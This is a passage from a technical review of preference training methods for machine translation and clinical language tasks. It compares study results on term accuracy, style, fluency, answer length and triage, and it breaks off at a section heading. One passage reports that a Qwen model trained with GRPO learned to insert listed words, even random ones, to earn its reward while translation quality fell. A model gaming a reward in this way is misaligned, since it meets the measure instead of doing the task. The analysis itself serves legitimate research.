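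The team combined these preference losses with supervised losses on the whole corrected sentence, on the term's tokens, or on both. The supervised losses matter because this preference loss, like DPO's, can leave both versions unlikely. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (Berger, Exel and colleagues, 2024) had made this argument a year earlier, using public post-edits and a version of the loss that kept the reference model. Its best models were trained with SFT first and then on preferences. For English to Russian, the score on XCOMET-XXL, a larger metric related to COMET, was 65.1 for the original Tower model, 93.6 after SFT and 94.8 after both stages. Much of the gain after SFT came because the model stopped translating its instructions instead of the source text.

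### What each stage added

In the terminology study, the team trained Tower Base to produce a baseline, then trained that baseline further on the same examples with one of six combinations of losses. The table marks the significant changes from the baseline.

| Model or further training | Weight on supervised loss | COMET | Term accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower Base 7B | – | 78.72 | 36.1% |
| Baseline (Tower Base after SFT) | 1 | 83.14 | 53.7% |
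| Term SFT | 1 | 82.74 (significant loss) | 56.1% |
| Sentence SFT + term SFT | 1 | 83.01 | 55.8% |
| Sentence SFT + sentence preference | 1 | 82.65 (significant loss) | 54.6% |
| Term SFT + term preference | 10 | 82.62 (significant loss) | 55.9% |
| Sentence SFT + term preference | 10 | 83.15 | 55.6% (significant gain) |
| All four losses | 10 | 83.03 | 56.3% (significant gain) |

Most of the improvement over Tower Base came from the first stage, SFT on the post-edits. The best model's second stage mixed supervised and preference losses, so not all of its gain can be credited to the rejected translations.

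Adding both preference losses to the two supervised ones raised accuracy from 55.8% to 56.3%. Adding the term preference loss to term SFT lowered it from 56.1% to 55.9%. The test has roughly 1,000 corrected terms, so these changes are about five terms gained and two lost. Even if two of these models differed on only 50 terms, the standard error of the difference in accuracy would be 0.7 points.

The study has no run that only continued SFT on whole sentences. Without one, some of the gain in every setting may have come from a change in how the team decided when to stop training. They used COMET on the validation set for the baseline and term accuracy for the later runs. The run with sentence-level preferences is also a weak test because the team kept the supervised loss weight at 1, even though they had noticed that the preference loss could overwhelm the supervised one. The other runs with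 a preference loss used a weight of 10.

The rejected translations may have added so little because they came from older systems. On the test terms, the baseline model repeated the older system's mistake 34.4% of the time. If the same is true of the training pairs, most of them discourage a term the model wouldn't have used anyway.

### Why 55.6% was significant and 56.1% was not

Berger and colleagues used approximate randomisation to compare each model with the baseline. As in McNemar's test, the p-value depends on how many terms changed in each direction as well as on the net gain.

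Suppose the test had exactly 1,000 terms. An accuracy of 55.6% would then be a net gain of 19 terms over the baseline. If the new model corrected 49 terms and got 30 wrong that the baseline had right, p would be about 0.04. An accuracy of 56.1% would be a net gain of 24 terms, but if that model corrected 112 and got 88 newly wrong, p would be about 0.10. A gain of 19 would be significant only if no more than about 85 terms switched between right and wrong, while a gain of 24 would be significant unless about 140 or more did.

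The team likewise interpret the missing significance as a sign of higher variance. Every test was against the baseline, and none compared a model trained on preferences with one trained only by SFT. The missing significance therefore doesn't show that term SFT works less well than the preference losses, since two gains may be equally large even if only one is significant. The team also report no correction for testing six models, so the two significant gains are less certain than they look.

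### What happened to overall translation quality

Three settings lost between 0.40 and 0.52 COMET points, all significantly. Two used training on terms alone, and the third was the sentence-level preference run with the low supervised weight. The team suggest that words such as "Übergabe" and "Übernahme" are so close in the model's internal representation that training the model to separate them disturbs other word choices. They conclude that SFT on full sentences has to continue alongside the term training.

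In the other three settings, COMET changed by +0.01, −0.11 and −0.13, and none of these changes was significant. These results do not establish that quality held up, which the team would have needed a non-inferiority test to claim. The model with the best term accuracy had the 0.11 drop in COMET, and its chrF score fell from 73.5 to 73.0.

COMET is also fairly imprecise by current standards. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report from Tencent's translation team, gives results from a 2026 comparison in which the correlation with human ratings of single segments was 0.61 for the public version of COMET and about 0.74 for the best LLM judges. The 0.61 figure doesn't apply directly to Berger and colleagues' retrained version.

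### When a valid variant counts as an error

The team's term matching allows for plural endings but not for a change in part of speech. The model gets no credit if it correctly rephrases a sentence with the verb "übertragen" where the post-editor used the noun "Übertragung".

Human translations also fall short on such tests. Dahan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Term Evaluation in Machine Translation*, checked French translations of English research papers and talks on language technology against an expert glossary of 1,642 concepts. The human reference translations used the glossary's term 81.5% of the time in the papers and 72.3% of the time in the talks. One reference sentence translates "reported speech" as both "parole rapportée" and "discours rapporté", and both are correct. French academic writers often vary their wording to avoid repetition.

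Dahan and colleagues then put the glossary terms in the prompts of four language models with 8 to 22 billion parameters. Accuracy rose to between 85% and 89% for the papers and between 78% and 87% for the talks, above the human translations in every case. At that level, higher accuracy no longer means a translation is closer to an expert's. The researchers also measured whether the translations kept the source's own variation, for example by translating an acronym as an acronym. With the glossary, this second score fell for all four models on the papers, while on the talks it fell for two and rose for two.

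Whether a variant is an error depends on what the glossary is for. If a company requires one name for a product or a safety control, any other wording is wrong. In the SAP data, the required term is one editor's choice from several valid translations, so some of the best model's "errors" (43.7%) are probably acceptable.

Quality metrics can have the opposite problem and reward a forbidden variant. *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (Liao and Melero, 2026) describes a glossary that prescribes the same Polish term, "klapa bagażnika", for both "boot lid" and "trunk lid", so a translation of "both the boot lid and the trunk lid" that follows the glossary has to repeat the term. CometKiwi gave a higher score to a version that broke the glossary to avoid the repetition.

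### Term accuracy and overall quality rank systems differently

*HardMTBench* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 translation systems on 10,000 difficult Chinese-English sentence pairs from 12 fields, including healthcare, law and finance. Each system translated in both directions. Gemini 3.1 Pro marked the terms in each pair, and term accuracy is the share of these terms whose marked translation appears in a system's output. The systems received no term list.

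An LLM judge gave GPT-5.5 the highest overall quality score, 92.0 out of 100 averaged over the two translation directions. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91.5 for quality and had the highest term accuracy, at 64.5%, though it may have benefited from having chosen the terms itself. Hy-MT2-30B-A3B, a specialised translation model from Tencent, had a wider gap between the two measures, with 89.2 for quality and 53.6% for term accuracy. Across all 22 systems, term accuracy varied by 25 points and quality by about 15.

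The same pattern appears across fields, with education texts averaging higher than science and technology texts for quality (90.3 against 87.7) but lower for term accuracy (49.5% against 66.1%). Li and colleagues attribute the higher term accuracy in science and technology to the stable standard names of technical concepts. Healthcare texts averaged 61.4% for terms. The researchers describe term accuracy as a strict lower bound because a correct paraphrase counts as a miss. The best system's score of 64.5% therefore doesn't mean that it got a third of the terms wrong.

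In November 2026, the *Hy-MT3* team reran the benchmark on the newest models, using the same judge model. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 92.0 for quality, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.9 and Gemini 4 Argon scored 91.3, all within a point of GPT-5.5's result in May. Scores this close to the ceiling can't show whether terminology has improved, and the team didn't measure term accuracy on this benchmark.

### Rewarding the required term directly

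The reinforcement-learning method GRPO can train directly on term accuracy, because a program can check whether a translation contains a given word. The French company Lingua Custodia used GRPO in the 2025 terminology task at WMT, the main machine translation conference. The sentence-level part of the task covered information technology texts translated from English into German, Spanish and Russian (Semenov, Huang and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Terminology Translation Task*).

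Liu, Qader and colleagues (2025), in *Lingua Custodia's participation at the WMT 2025 Terminology shared task*, started with two instruction-tuned models of 4 billion parameters. They ran SFT on 30,000 sentence pairs with the required terms in the prompt, then GRPO on another 3,000. The model wrote 16 translations for each prompt. The reward gave equal weight to BLEU and to the share of required terms that appeared.

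| Model and stage | Terms, German | Terms, Spanish | Terms, Russian | CometKiwi, German | CometKiwi, Spanish | CometKiwi, Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.3% | 52.4% | 42.8% | 79.79 | 81.06 | 80.35 |
| Qwen3-4B, SFT | 55.4% | 58.9% | 41.4% | 77.55 | 80.60 | 79.42 |
| Qwen3-4B, SFT + GRPO | 70.5% | 62.1% | 55.5% | 70.62 | 76.31 | 73.88 |
| Gemma3-4B | 55.6% | 54.7% | 40.1% | 78.87 | 81.06 | 80.25 |
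| Gemma3-4B, SFT | 55.6% | 57.3% | 39.9% | 79.24 | 81.48 | 80.38 |
| Gemma3-4B, SFT + GRPO | 69.8% | 61.0% | 46.7% | 78.73 | 80.17 | 80.08 |

GRPO added 14 to 15 points to the SFT models' term accuracy in German, 7 to 14 in Russian and only 3 to 4 in Spanish. But Qwen's CometKiwi score in German was 9 points below the original model's, while Gemma lost less than a point in any language. The team report no significance tests, but the German gains are far larger than any in the SAP study.

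That doesn't make GRPO better than preference training for choosing terms. Lingua Custodia's model only had to use the word given in its prompt, whereas the SAP model had to work out which word was right. Lingua Custodia's reward was also nearly the same as the test measure. A model can earn that reward by inserting the listed words even if the sentence gets worse, and Qwen seems to have learned to do this. When the prompts listed random words from the source text instead of real terms, Qwen used at least 95% of them after GRPO, and its CometKiwi score in German dropped to 69.05.

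A system from the Chinese company Meituan is closer to the SAP problem, because it is meant to know the company's terms without a glossary in the prompt. In *Bridging the Terminology Gap*, Wei, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with SFT and then with GRPO, using a reward for terms and overall quality. Term accuracy rose from 44.6% to 94.0%, but they don't report how much each stage contributed to this gain, and they used 5.5 million training examples. Experts also compared translations of 1,568 business documents from four anonymous systems, including an SFT-only model. They judged fluency and cultural fit as well as terms, and chose the full model's translation as the best for 57.3% of documents and the SFT-only model's for 10.9%.

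*North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cohere, a Canadian AI company, used DPO to teach a model to follow glossaries. The team had a language model replace the names in an approved translation with equally valid alternatives. The rewritten version became the chosen answer, the original became the rejected one, and the prompt listed the new terms. Because the two answers differ only in their terms and are equally good without the glossary, the model has to read the glossary to tell which is preferred. In half the documents, the team also listed terms that didn't occur in the text, so that the model wouldn't be rewarded for copying every entry.

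The finished model followed the glossary 89.7% of the time on the WMT 2025 tests, compared with 68.7% for Command A+, a general model built on the same foundation. The two models also differ by SFT and reinforcement learning, so DPO's share of the gain is unknown. Gemma 4 31B, another general model, scored 92.1%, which suggests that special training is no longer necessary for following a clear glossary.

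Fine-tuning can still help on harder tasks. In GGLab's *Sigturk Shared Task Eacl26* (2026), a fine-tuned model with 4 billion parameters beat GPT-5.2 at correcting terms in English-Turkish scientific translations, though models remained well behind human experts.

The choice of training examples can matter as much as the loss. Liao and Melero fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter translation model with ordinary SFT and varied only the share of "hard" examples, those where an earlier version of the model had missed at least one required term. Term accuracy rose from 78.7% with no hard examples to 89.9% when all the terminology examples were hard, a gain of 11.2 points (95% interval 9.5 to 12.8). The amount of data was the same, and chrF didn't fall. The SAP examples are also corrections, but of mistakes by older systems. An easy next experiment would be to select the examples that the baseline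 model itself gets wrong, with or without a preference loss.

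## Does preference training make specialist text more fluent, and at what cost?

Standard DPO barely improved style or fluency in the most direct test on specialist translation, published by Amazon's translation group in September 2026. A modified loss improved both by a wide margin but made the Hindi translations less accurate. In other studies, preference training also changed answer length and made correct statements less likely.

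People often use "fluent" for several properties at once. Each can change without the others, so each needs its own check.

| Property | Example of a failure in a discharge note | What a checker needs | Common measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical fluency | "The patient were given fluids" | The text | Ratings, or marked errors in grammar and punctuation |
| House style | Long formal sentences where the hospital wants short plain ones | The text and the style guide | Pass or fail against the guide |
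| Length | Two pages about an overnight stay | The text | Number of words or tokens |
| Factual accuracy | "Acute kidney injury" for a patient with healthy kidneys | The text and the patient's record | Marked additions, omissions and errors |

A single preference between two notes can reflect any of the four.

### Why DPO failed on corrections of an older system

Dhaipule and colleagues wanted the instruction-tuned GPT-OSS 120B to follow a company style guide when translating into Hindi and Turkish. Their human feedback was out of date because it came from post-edits of drafts by older, weaker translation systems, and collecting new post-edits for every new model would have cost too much. In each preference pair, the post-edit was the chosen answer and the old system's draft was the rejected one. For Hindi, a classifier kept about 24,000 post-edits that made the wording more conversational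 or tidied the punctuation. For Turkish, the team used 10,000 unfiltered post-edits.

They call such pairs "stale" because the chosen answer is better than the new model's own translation in a few respects, such as style, and worse in most others. Post-editors correct a draft rather than translate from scratch, so the Hindi post-edits stayed close to the old drafts. Turning a draft into its post-edit took an average of 0.43 edits per word, while turning GPT-OSS's translation into the same post-edit took 0.52.

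After standard DPO, the share of Hindi segments that passed all seven quality checks changed by −0.4 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.3 across five rounds of translation by the same trained model. For Turkish, the change was −0.2 points. Dhaipule and colleagues point to three weaknesses in DPO's loss. It depends only on the gap between the two answers, so training may make an inferior post-edit more likely. It doesn't protect the model's own translation, which is often better than both answers but isn't part of the pair. It also adds up all the tokens, which makes it an imprecise way to correct the few words that break the style guide.

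As in the SAP terminology study, the old drafts may also have had little effect as rejected answers, because GPT-OSS was already unlikely to write them.

### StalePO's three changes

The team's own method, StalePO, lowers the probability of both answers. If r_w and r_l are beta times the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected answers, as in DPO, the main term of its loss is

σ(r_w) − σ(r_w − r_l)

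The second part falls as the gap between the answers grows, as in DPO. The first part rises if the chosen answer becomes more likely. In the kidney example with β = 0.1, the whole term starts at 0. It falls to −0.10 if the chosen phrase gains 1 nat and the rejected one loses 4, and to −0.15 if the chosen phrase loses 1 nat and the rejected one loses 6. The DPO loss is the same in both cases because the gap grows by 5 nats each time. StalePO therefore encourages likelihood displacement, which makes sense only because the chosen answer is a poor target.

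The lost probability has to go somewhere, so the team added an anchor. Before training, they sampled GPT-OSS's own translation of each segment, y_b, and they added the penalty

max(0, log [P_ref(y_b|x) / P(y_b|x)])

The penalty is zero while the model's original translation is at least as likely as it was before training, and it grows if that translation becomes less likely.

StalePO's third change works token by token. An answer's total log-probability can stay the same while the model gives far too much probability to one word and less to another. At every position, StalePO measures the KL divergence between the reference model's and the trained model's next-token probabilities. It then adds a quarter of the summed divergence to each answer's log-ratio. This is meant to keep changes local and stop the model from concentrating probability on a few words.

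| Training on the Hindi data | Change in all-pass rate (points) |
|---|---|
| SFT on the post-edits | +1.8 |
| DPO | −0.4 |
| DPO with the anchor | −0.2 |
| DPO with the token-level term | +0.5 |
| Downward term alone | +0.6 |
| Downward term and anchor | +7.4 |
| StalePO (all three) | +14.9 |

Using the downward and token-level terms without the anchor also gave results close to the base model's. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the gap between the last two rows is less certain than it looks from their small standard deviations (0.8 and 0.4).

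### What the LLM judges and the translators found

The next table gives changes from the base model in percentage points. Company policy prevented the team from publishing the pass rates themselves.

| Check | SFT, Hindi, LLM judges | StalePO, Hindi, LLM judges | StalePO, Hindi, translators | StalePO, Turkish, LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legality | −1.7 | −0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Markup | −0.8 | −1.1 | 0.0 | +0.1 |
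| Terminology | −3.3 | −2.0 | +0.8 | +1.6 |
| Local conventions | −0.5 | −0.6 | 0.0 | +0.3 |
| Style | +2.0 | +20.9 | +15.9 | +2.3 |
| Accuracy | +1.5 | −5.4 | −3.5 | +1.0 |
| Fluency | +12.1 | +16.5 | +37.3 | +1.3 |
| All seven passed | +1.8 | +14.9 | +13.8 | +4.6 |

The LLM judges and the translators nearly agree on the overall gain in Hindi, but they differ on fluency and terminology. The translators found more than twice as much improvement in fluency as the judges did. By the translators' marks, the share of segments that passed on fluency rose 23.5 points more than the share that passed every check, so many newly fluent segments still failed on something else. By the judges' marks, the difference was only 1.6 points. The two groups also disagree on whether terminology improved or got worse. The translators marked fewer segments than the judges, which may account for part of the disagreement.

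The fall in accuracy is probably real. By the rule of thumb from Wang's study of evaluation noise, the standard error for the translators' 2,000 segments is at most about 1.1 points, so the 3.5-point fall is at least three standard errors. The gain of 0.8 in terminology could easily be due to chance. Most of the lost accuracy came from minor errors in which the model left some text untranslated, while mistranslations and omissions hardly changed. Under the style guide, translations should use everyday English loanwords in Hindi script, such as "enter", instead of formal Sanskrit-derived words. The model may have overapplied this preference.

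SFT on the same post-edits achieved most of StalePO's fluency gain, as scored by LLM judges, and slightly raised the accuracy score. But it hardly improved style, and terminology got worse. On this evidence, a team that mainly wants better grammar and punctuation may not need preference pairs. StalePO's distinctive gain was in style, but its accuracy fell.

Scores based on the post-edits would have led to a different choice of model. SFT raised BLEU from 37.4 to 45.8 and DPO raised it to 39.1, while StalePO lowered it to 36.4. StalePO also had the lowest COMET score, at 82.9 compared with 83.6 for the base model. Dhaipule and colleagues argue that these measures penalise the loanwords the style guide requires. They also warn against using StalePO when the post-edits are better than the model's output throughout, because imitation then works better. Vieira and colleagues were closer to that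 situation, because their approved translations were far better than their base model's drafts.

### Does accuracy have to fall when fluency rises?

Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025) proved in *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* that translation systems face a trade-off between accuracy and naturalness. They define accuracy by comparing translations with the source or a reference. Naturalness is a property of a system's output as a whole, and is perfect if nobody could reliably tell the translations from text originally written in the target language. In their example, the German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett" can be translated as "My teacher is nice", which is natural English but omits that the teacher is a woman, or as "My female teacher is nice", which keeps this information but sounds odd.

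Under the theorem, the best accuracy that any system could reach either stays level or falls as the required naturalness rises. This result depends on judging naturalness by a standard that doesn't depend on the source language. A system below the limit can still improve in both accuracy and naturalness, as StalePO did slightly in Turkish and SFT did in Hindi. The theorem alone therefore doesn't explain why StalePO lost accuracy in Hindi.

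Averages can hide a trade-off between accuracy and fluency. *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation* (2024) found that human scores for the two rise together across a whole corpus, but move in opposite directions among translations of the same segment. One likely reason for the corpus-wide pattern is that easy sentences score well on both. To see whether a gain in fluency came with a loss of accuracy, researchers need to compare different versions of the same sentence.

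### Longer answers, and attempts to stop them

The best-known side effect of DPO is longer answers. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on human preferences between dialogue replies and between summaries. The chosen answers were only slightly longer than the rejected ones: 79.6 tokens against 75.7 for dialogue, and 37.9 against 35.2 for summaries. Yet the DPO models wrote answers about twice as long on average. Lower values of beta made the answers longer still.

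To find out why, Park and colleagues examined the reward implied by each answer's log-ratio. This reward had little or no relation to length among answers in the dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variation among new answers from the trained model. DPO trains only on stored answers, so training does not correct a bias that appears in new ones.

R-DPO corrects for length by adding α × (length of chosen − length of rejected) to the margin. With α = 0.01, a chosen answer that is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one starts with a margin of 0.5. Its gradient weight is then 0.38 instead of 0.5, so the pair has less influence. If the chosen answer is 50 tokens shorter, the weight is 0.62. Among models with similar average lengths, R-DPO's win rate, with GPT-4 as the judge, was nearly 20% higher for dialogue and 15% higher for summaries.

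Later results are less encouraging. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025), which repeated DPO over several rounds, R-DPO shortened answers by only about 6%. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026), which used the votes of 227 annotators, found that DPO lengthened answers less than Park and colleagues had found. Answers grew from 289 to 385 tokens for a 0.5-billion-parameter model and from 310 to 378 for an 8-billion-parameter model. A mild version of R-DPO removed 77% to 89% of this increase, but the models then favoured the shorter answer more than the annotators' votes justified. At a published strength of α = 0.02, R-DPO cut the smaller model's answers to 138 tokens but increased its use of Markdown formatting from 58% to 70%.

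Ferrara and colleagues instead add a learned number to the margin to represent the annotators' shared taste for long answers. This removed about half the growth. They also prove that votes alone can't separate a bias from a real advantage. If every annotator favours long answers, the votes look the same whether those answers are better or the annotators are biased. A hospital would therefore have to decide how much detail it wants in discharge notes.

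The source of the preference labels also affects answer length. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, a model trained on GPT-4o's preferences wrote answers about 200 characters longer than one trained on pairs in which the larger model's answer was always labelled as better.

### When the rejected answer is correct

DPO can also shorten answers if the chosen ones are short. In *Style-Debiased DPO*, Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026) studied a more serious consequence of style differences between chosen and rejected answers. They continued the pretraining of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on facts that change over time, then built preference pairs from questions about those facts. Each pair used a reference answer as the chosen one and the trained model's own answer as the rejected one. An LLM judge rated 85% of the rejected answers as factually correct and different from the chosen answer only in style.

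DPO lowers the probability of the whole rejected answer, including its facts. Accuracy fell from 88.5% before DPO to 73.8% after it. The researchers then reversed the pairs whose rejected answer was correct, so that training made those answers more likely. They gave each reversed pair a weight of p/(1 − p), where p is the share of pairs with a real factual difference. Here p was 0.148, so the weight was 0.17. This weighting makes the total push towards the chosen style equal to the push away from it at the start of training. Accuracy rose to 98.2%.

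Each of these figures comes from a single run, but two other base models showed the same pattern. On questions about long stories, reversing pairs gave a smaller gain, from 56.2% to 59.2%. Adjusting only for length gave 57.3%, so length was only part of the problem.

Post-edits carry a similar risk. If an editor changes a correct sentence only to match the house style, DPO trains the model to avoid the original. Labelling each edit as a correction of fact or of style would let developers treat the two kinds differently.

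### The recognisable style of post-trained models

Even without a style guide, tuned models tend to write in a recognisable style, with polished phrasing, hedges and regular structure. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) compared three continuations of the same human-written openings: the human original, one from a base model that had only been pretrained, and one from that model's post-trained version. The texts included scientific abstracts, news and essays, and the team kept only continuations close in length to the human text.

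The post-trained models' text shared the fewest and shortest runs of words with a large collection of writing from before 2023. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI text, flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' text and 9.2% of the base models' text. Part of the difference arose because the post-trained models received their prompts in a chat format. With identical prompts, the gap was still between 31 and 90 percentage points for three pairs of models. Even so, an LLM judge preferred the post-trained version for fluency in 94% of comparisons, counting each tie as half a win.

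To reduce the effect, the team averaged each model's activations over its generated text and subtracted the base model's average from the post-trained model's. They then removed the resulting direction from the post-trained model's activations as it generated text. Pangram's detection rate fell by 73 to 98 points for seven of the 11 models, while removing random directions had almost no effect. Removing the direction also made the text less fluent, by 0.76 points on the judge's five-point scale, but it still scored 0.81 points higher than the base models' text. Some outputs became plainer, and a few ungrammatical.

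The study doesn't isolate DPO's contribution. For two model families, the team repeated the ablation after each training stage. Averaged over the five kinds of text, Pangram's detection rate fell by these amounts:

| Model family | After SFT | After DPO | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 42.9 points | 3.2 points | 6.1 points |
| OLMo 3 7B | −5.2 points (a rise) | 5.4 points | 5.8 points |

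Anand and colleagues conclude that SFT generally introduces the most stable part of the style, although the OLMo result doesn't fit this conclusion. The figures measure how much of the style the ablation can remove at each stage, which may differ from how much that stage added. Pangram still flagged 99% of the final Tülu model's text before ablation, so DPO may have spread the style over more directions.

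Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, offer more direct evidence that preference training relies on style, although they used SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model. Using general preference pairs, they trained an adapter to strengthen or weaken labelled features inside Gemma 2 models. In the smaller model, cancelling the adapter's changes to style and formatting features raised the loss from 2.58 to 5.12, while cancelling its changes to features for concepts such as honesty and safety raised it only to 2.63. The larger model showed a smaller difference in the same direction. The exact ratio between the two effects is uncertain because an automatic classifier sorted the features, with moderate to good agreement with human labels.

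### Fluent explanations that don't support the answer

A well-written explanation can also fail to support its conclusion. In *RLearner-LLM*, Bao, Denny and colleagues (2026) argue that people and LLM judges prefer long, polished text to logically supported text. They tested an alternative to these preferences on explanations of multiple-choice answers in university biology, medicine and law.

The team first used SFT on 13,211 explanations written by undergraduates. The resulting models wrote three explanations for each of 500 questions, and two automatic scorers rated them. An entailment model estimated the probability that the explanation implies the correct answer. A second language model, the verifier, rated the explanation's quality from 1 to 5, which the team rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The simpler version of the method averages the two scores:

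H = 0.5 × entailment + 0.5 × verifier rating

The other version multiplies the scores, subtracts a penalty for length and excludes explanations that cover too little of the correct answer. DPO used only pairs whose scores differed by at least 0.05, which left 143 to 632 pairs per run. Each course had 100 test questions. The table gives average entailment after SFT and then after DPO.

| Course | LLaMA-2-13B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma 4 E4B |
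|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Cardiff | 0.06 → 0.32 | 0.20 → 0.18 | 0.21 → 0.35 |
| Biology, Sydney | 0.05 → 0.36 | 0.17 → 0.23 | 0.25 → 0.23 |
| Law, Auckland | 0.27 → 0.32 | 0.32 → 0.23 | 0.39 → 0.44 |
| Medicine, UK, year 1 | 0.09 → 0.43 | 0.25 → 0.21 | 0.30 → 0.39 |
| Medicine, UK, year 2 | 0.23 → 0.39 | 0.16 → 0.20 | 0.16 → 0.39 |

Entailment rose in 11 of the 15 cases, and most for LLaMA-2, which had started lowest in most courses. Bao and colleagues used the same entailment model to choose the training pairs and score the test, so some of the gain may come from learning what that model scores highly, a risk they acknowledge. Their other measure, how much of the correct answer's wording the explanation covers, sometimes moved the opposite way. It rose for Qwen in all five courses, including the three where entailment fell. For Gemma on the Cardiff questions, it fell from 75% to 65% while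 entailment rose.

The team's main evidence that judges favour fluent text over logic is that GPT-4o-mini preferred the SFT version of LLaMA-2 to a DPO version in 69 of 100 cases, although the DPO version had higher entailment. The SFT answers were much longer. But the team had trained that DPO version on the verifier's ratings alone, and this still raised its entailment on the Cardiff questions from 0.06 to 0.29, so an ordinary quality rating produced most of LLaMA-2's gain there. With Qwen on the same course, training on the verifier's ratings alone lowered entailment to 0.14, and so did training on the entailment score alone.

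GPT-4o-mini also preferred the finished Qwen model's answers to those of its SFT version in 95 of 100 cases, and preferred its own answers to the finished model's in 95 of 100. The team attribute the second result to a bias towards length, but GPT-4o-mini's answers may have been better. Entailment scores can't show whether they were, because they don't measure whether an explanation is true. An explanation that gives the wrong mechanism for a disease but names the right option can still score highly.

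## What do comparisons on clinical tasks show?

Two detailed comparisons of SFT and DPO on clinical tasks produced different results. Savage and colleagues found that DPO improved on SFT in clinical reasoning, summaries and most of their triage tests. Liu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, found little gain from DPO on treatment decisions and a severe loss in diagnosis.

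### Four tasks at three stages of training

Besides the open-ended exam questions, Savage and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B three tasks. The classification task was to determine from a short case whether the patient had a urinary tract infection, a diagnosis that required both white blood cells in the urine and urinary symptoms. The summary task was to condense a discharge note into two or three sentences. The triage task was to determine, from a message sent by a patient at a Stanford clinic, whether a physician or a medical assistant should reply and whether the message was urgent.

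The team scored classification and triage with F1, which combines precision (the share of items a model puts in a category that belong there) and recall (the share of items belonging there that it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Task (test items) | Model | Base | SFT | DPO | p, SFT against base | p, DPO against SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, F1 (200) | Llama 3 | 0.63 | 0.98 | 0.95 | <0.001 | 0.55 |
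| | Mistral | 0.73 | 0.97 | 0.97 | <0.001 | >0.99 |
| Reasoning, accuracy (410) | Llama 3 | 7% | 28% | 36% | <0.001 | 0.003 |
| | Mistral | 22% | 33% | 40% | <0.001 | 0.004 |
| Summaries, rating from 1 to 5 (300) | Llama 3 | 4.11 | 4.21 | 4.34 | 0.005 | <0.001 |
| | Mistral | 3.93 | 3.98 | 4.08 | 0.04 | <0.001 |
| Triage, who replies, F1 (200) | Llama 3 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.15 | <0.001 |
| | Mistral | 0.49 | 0.52 or 0.58 | 0.66 | >0.99 | <0.001 |
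| Triage, urgency, F1 (200) | Llama 3 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.53 | <0.001 |
| | Mistral | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.05 | >0.99 |

The p-values come from paired t-tests for the summaries and McNemar's test for everything else. McNemar's test compares numbers of correct answers, so the p-values beside the F1 scores aren't for differences in F1. The team treated a result as significant only if p was below 0.01. DPO beat SFT by that standard in seven of the ten comparisons.

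The last column compares DPO with SFT, not with the base model. Savage and colleagues say so explicitly only for classification, but the same must be true for reasoning. After DPO, Llama 3 answered about 119 more of the 410 questions correctly than the base model did, and a gain that large would have a p-value far below 0.003.

### How many answers changed

Llama 3's rise from 28% to 36% is a net gain of about 33 questions. The article doesn't give the number of discordant questions, but the p-value allows an estimate. McNemar's statistic is roughly the squared net gain divided by the number of discordant questions, and p = 0.003 corresponds to a statistic of about 8.8. That implies about 120 discordant questions, of which roughly 76 became correct after DPO and roughly 43 became wrong. Because the published figures are rounded, the total could be from about 90 to 150.

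On this estimate, the 95% interval for the gain is about 3 to 13 points, and the DPO model got wrong more than a third of the roughly 115 questions that the SFT model had answered correctly. The same calculation for Mistral gives about 100 discordant questions.

At least two physicians graded every answer, and they agreed on 97.2% of questions. The methods section doesn't mention whether the physicians knew which model had written each answer.

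### Llama 3 missed more urgent messages after DPO

The F1 scores for triage do not show a loss that could matter to patients. *Fine Tuning Large Language Models for Medicine* (Savage, Ma and colleagues, 2024), a preprint of the same study, also gives sensitivity and specificity. For urgency, sensitivity is the share of urgent messages that the model marks as urgent, and specificity is the share of non-urgent messages that it marks as non-urgent.

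| Decision | Model | Sensitivity, SFT → DPO | Specificity, SFT → DPO | F1, SFT → DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs a physician | Llama 3 | 34% → 80% | 99% → 84% | 0.58 → 0.74 |
| | Mistral | 25% → 64% | 95% → 89% | 0.52 or 0.58 → 0.66 |
| Urgent | Llama 3 | 76% → 63% | 69% → 90% | 0.79 → 0.91 |
| | Mistral | 64% → 76% | 83% → 78% | 0.87 → 0.85 |

Llama 3's F1 score rose significantly after DPO, but the share of urgent messages it missed also rose, from 24% to 37%. Mistral found more of the urgent messages after DPO, though its F1 score fell slightly.

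This is probably because the F1 scores describe the non-urgent messages. A model that finds only 63% of urgent messages can't have an F1 score above 0.77 for that category, so the published 0.91 must measure something else. All six urgency scores, including those of the two base models, fit the sensitivity and specificity figures if the scores are for non-urgent messages and about 83% of the messages are non-urgent.

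The average of sensitivity and specificity gives urgent and non-urgent messages equal weight. On that measure, DPO improved both models about equally, by 4 points for Llama 3 and 3.5 for Mistral. A clinic most concerned about missed emergencies would prefer the Mistral result, which counts as a null finding in the article.

The article gives two different F1 scores for Mistral after SFT on choosing who replies, 0.52 in the abstract and 0.58 in the results section. The table's sensitivity and specificity figures fit 0.52 much better.

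### GPT-4 wrote the preferred summaries and graded the results

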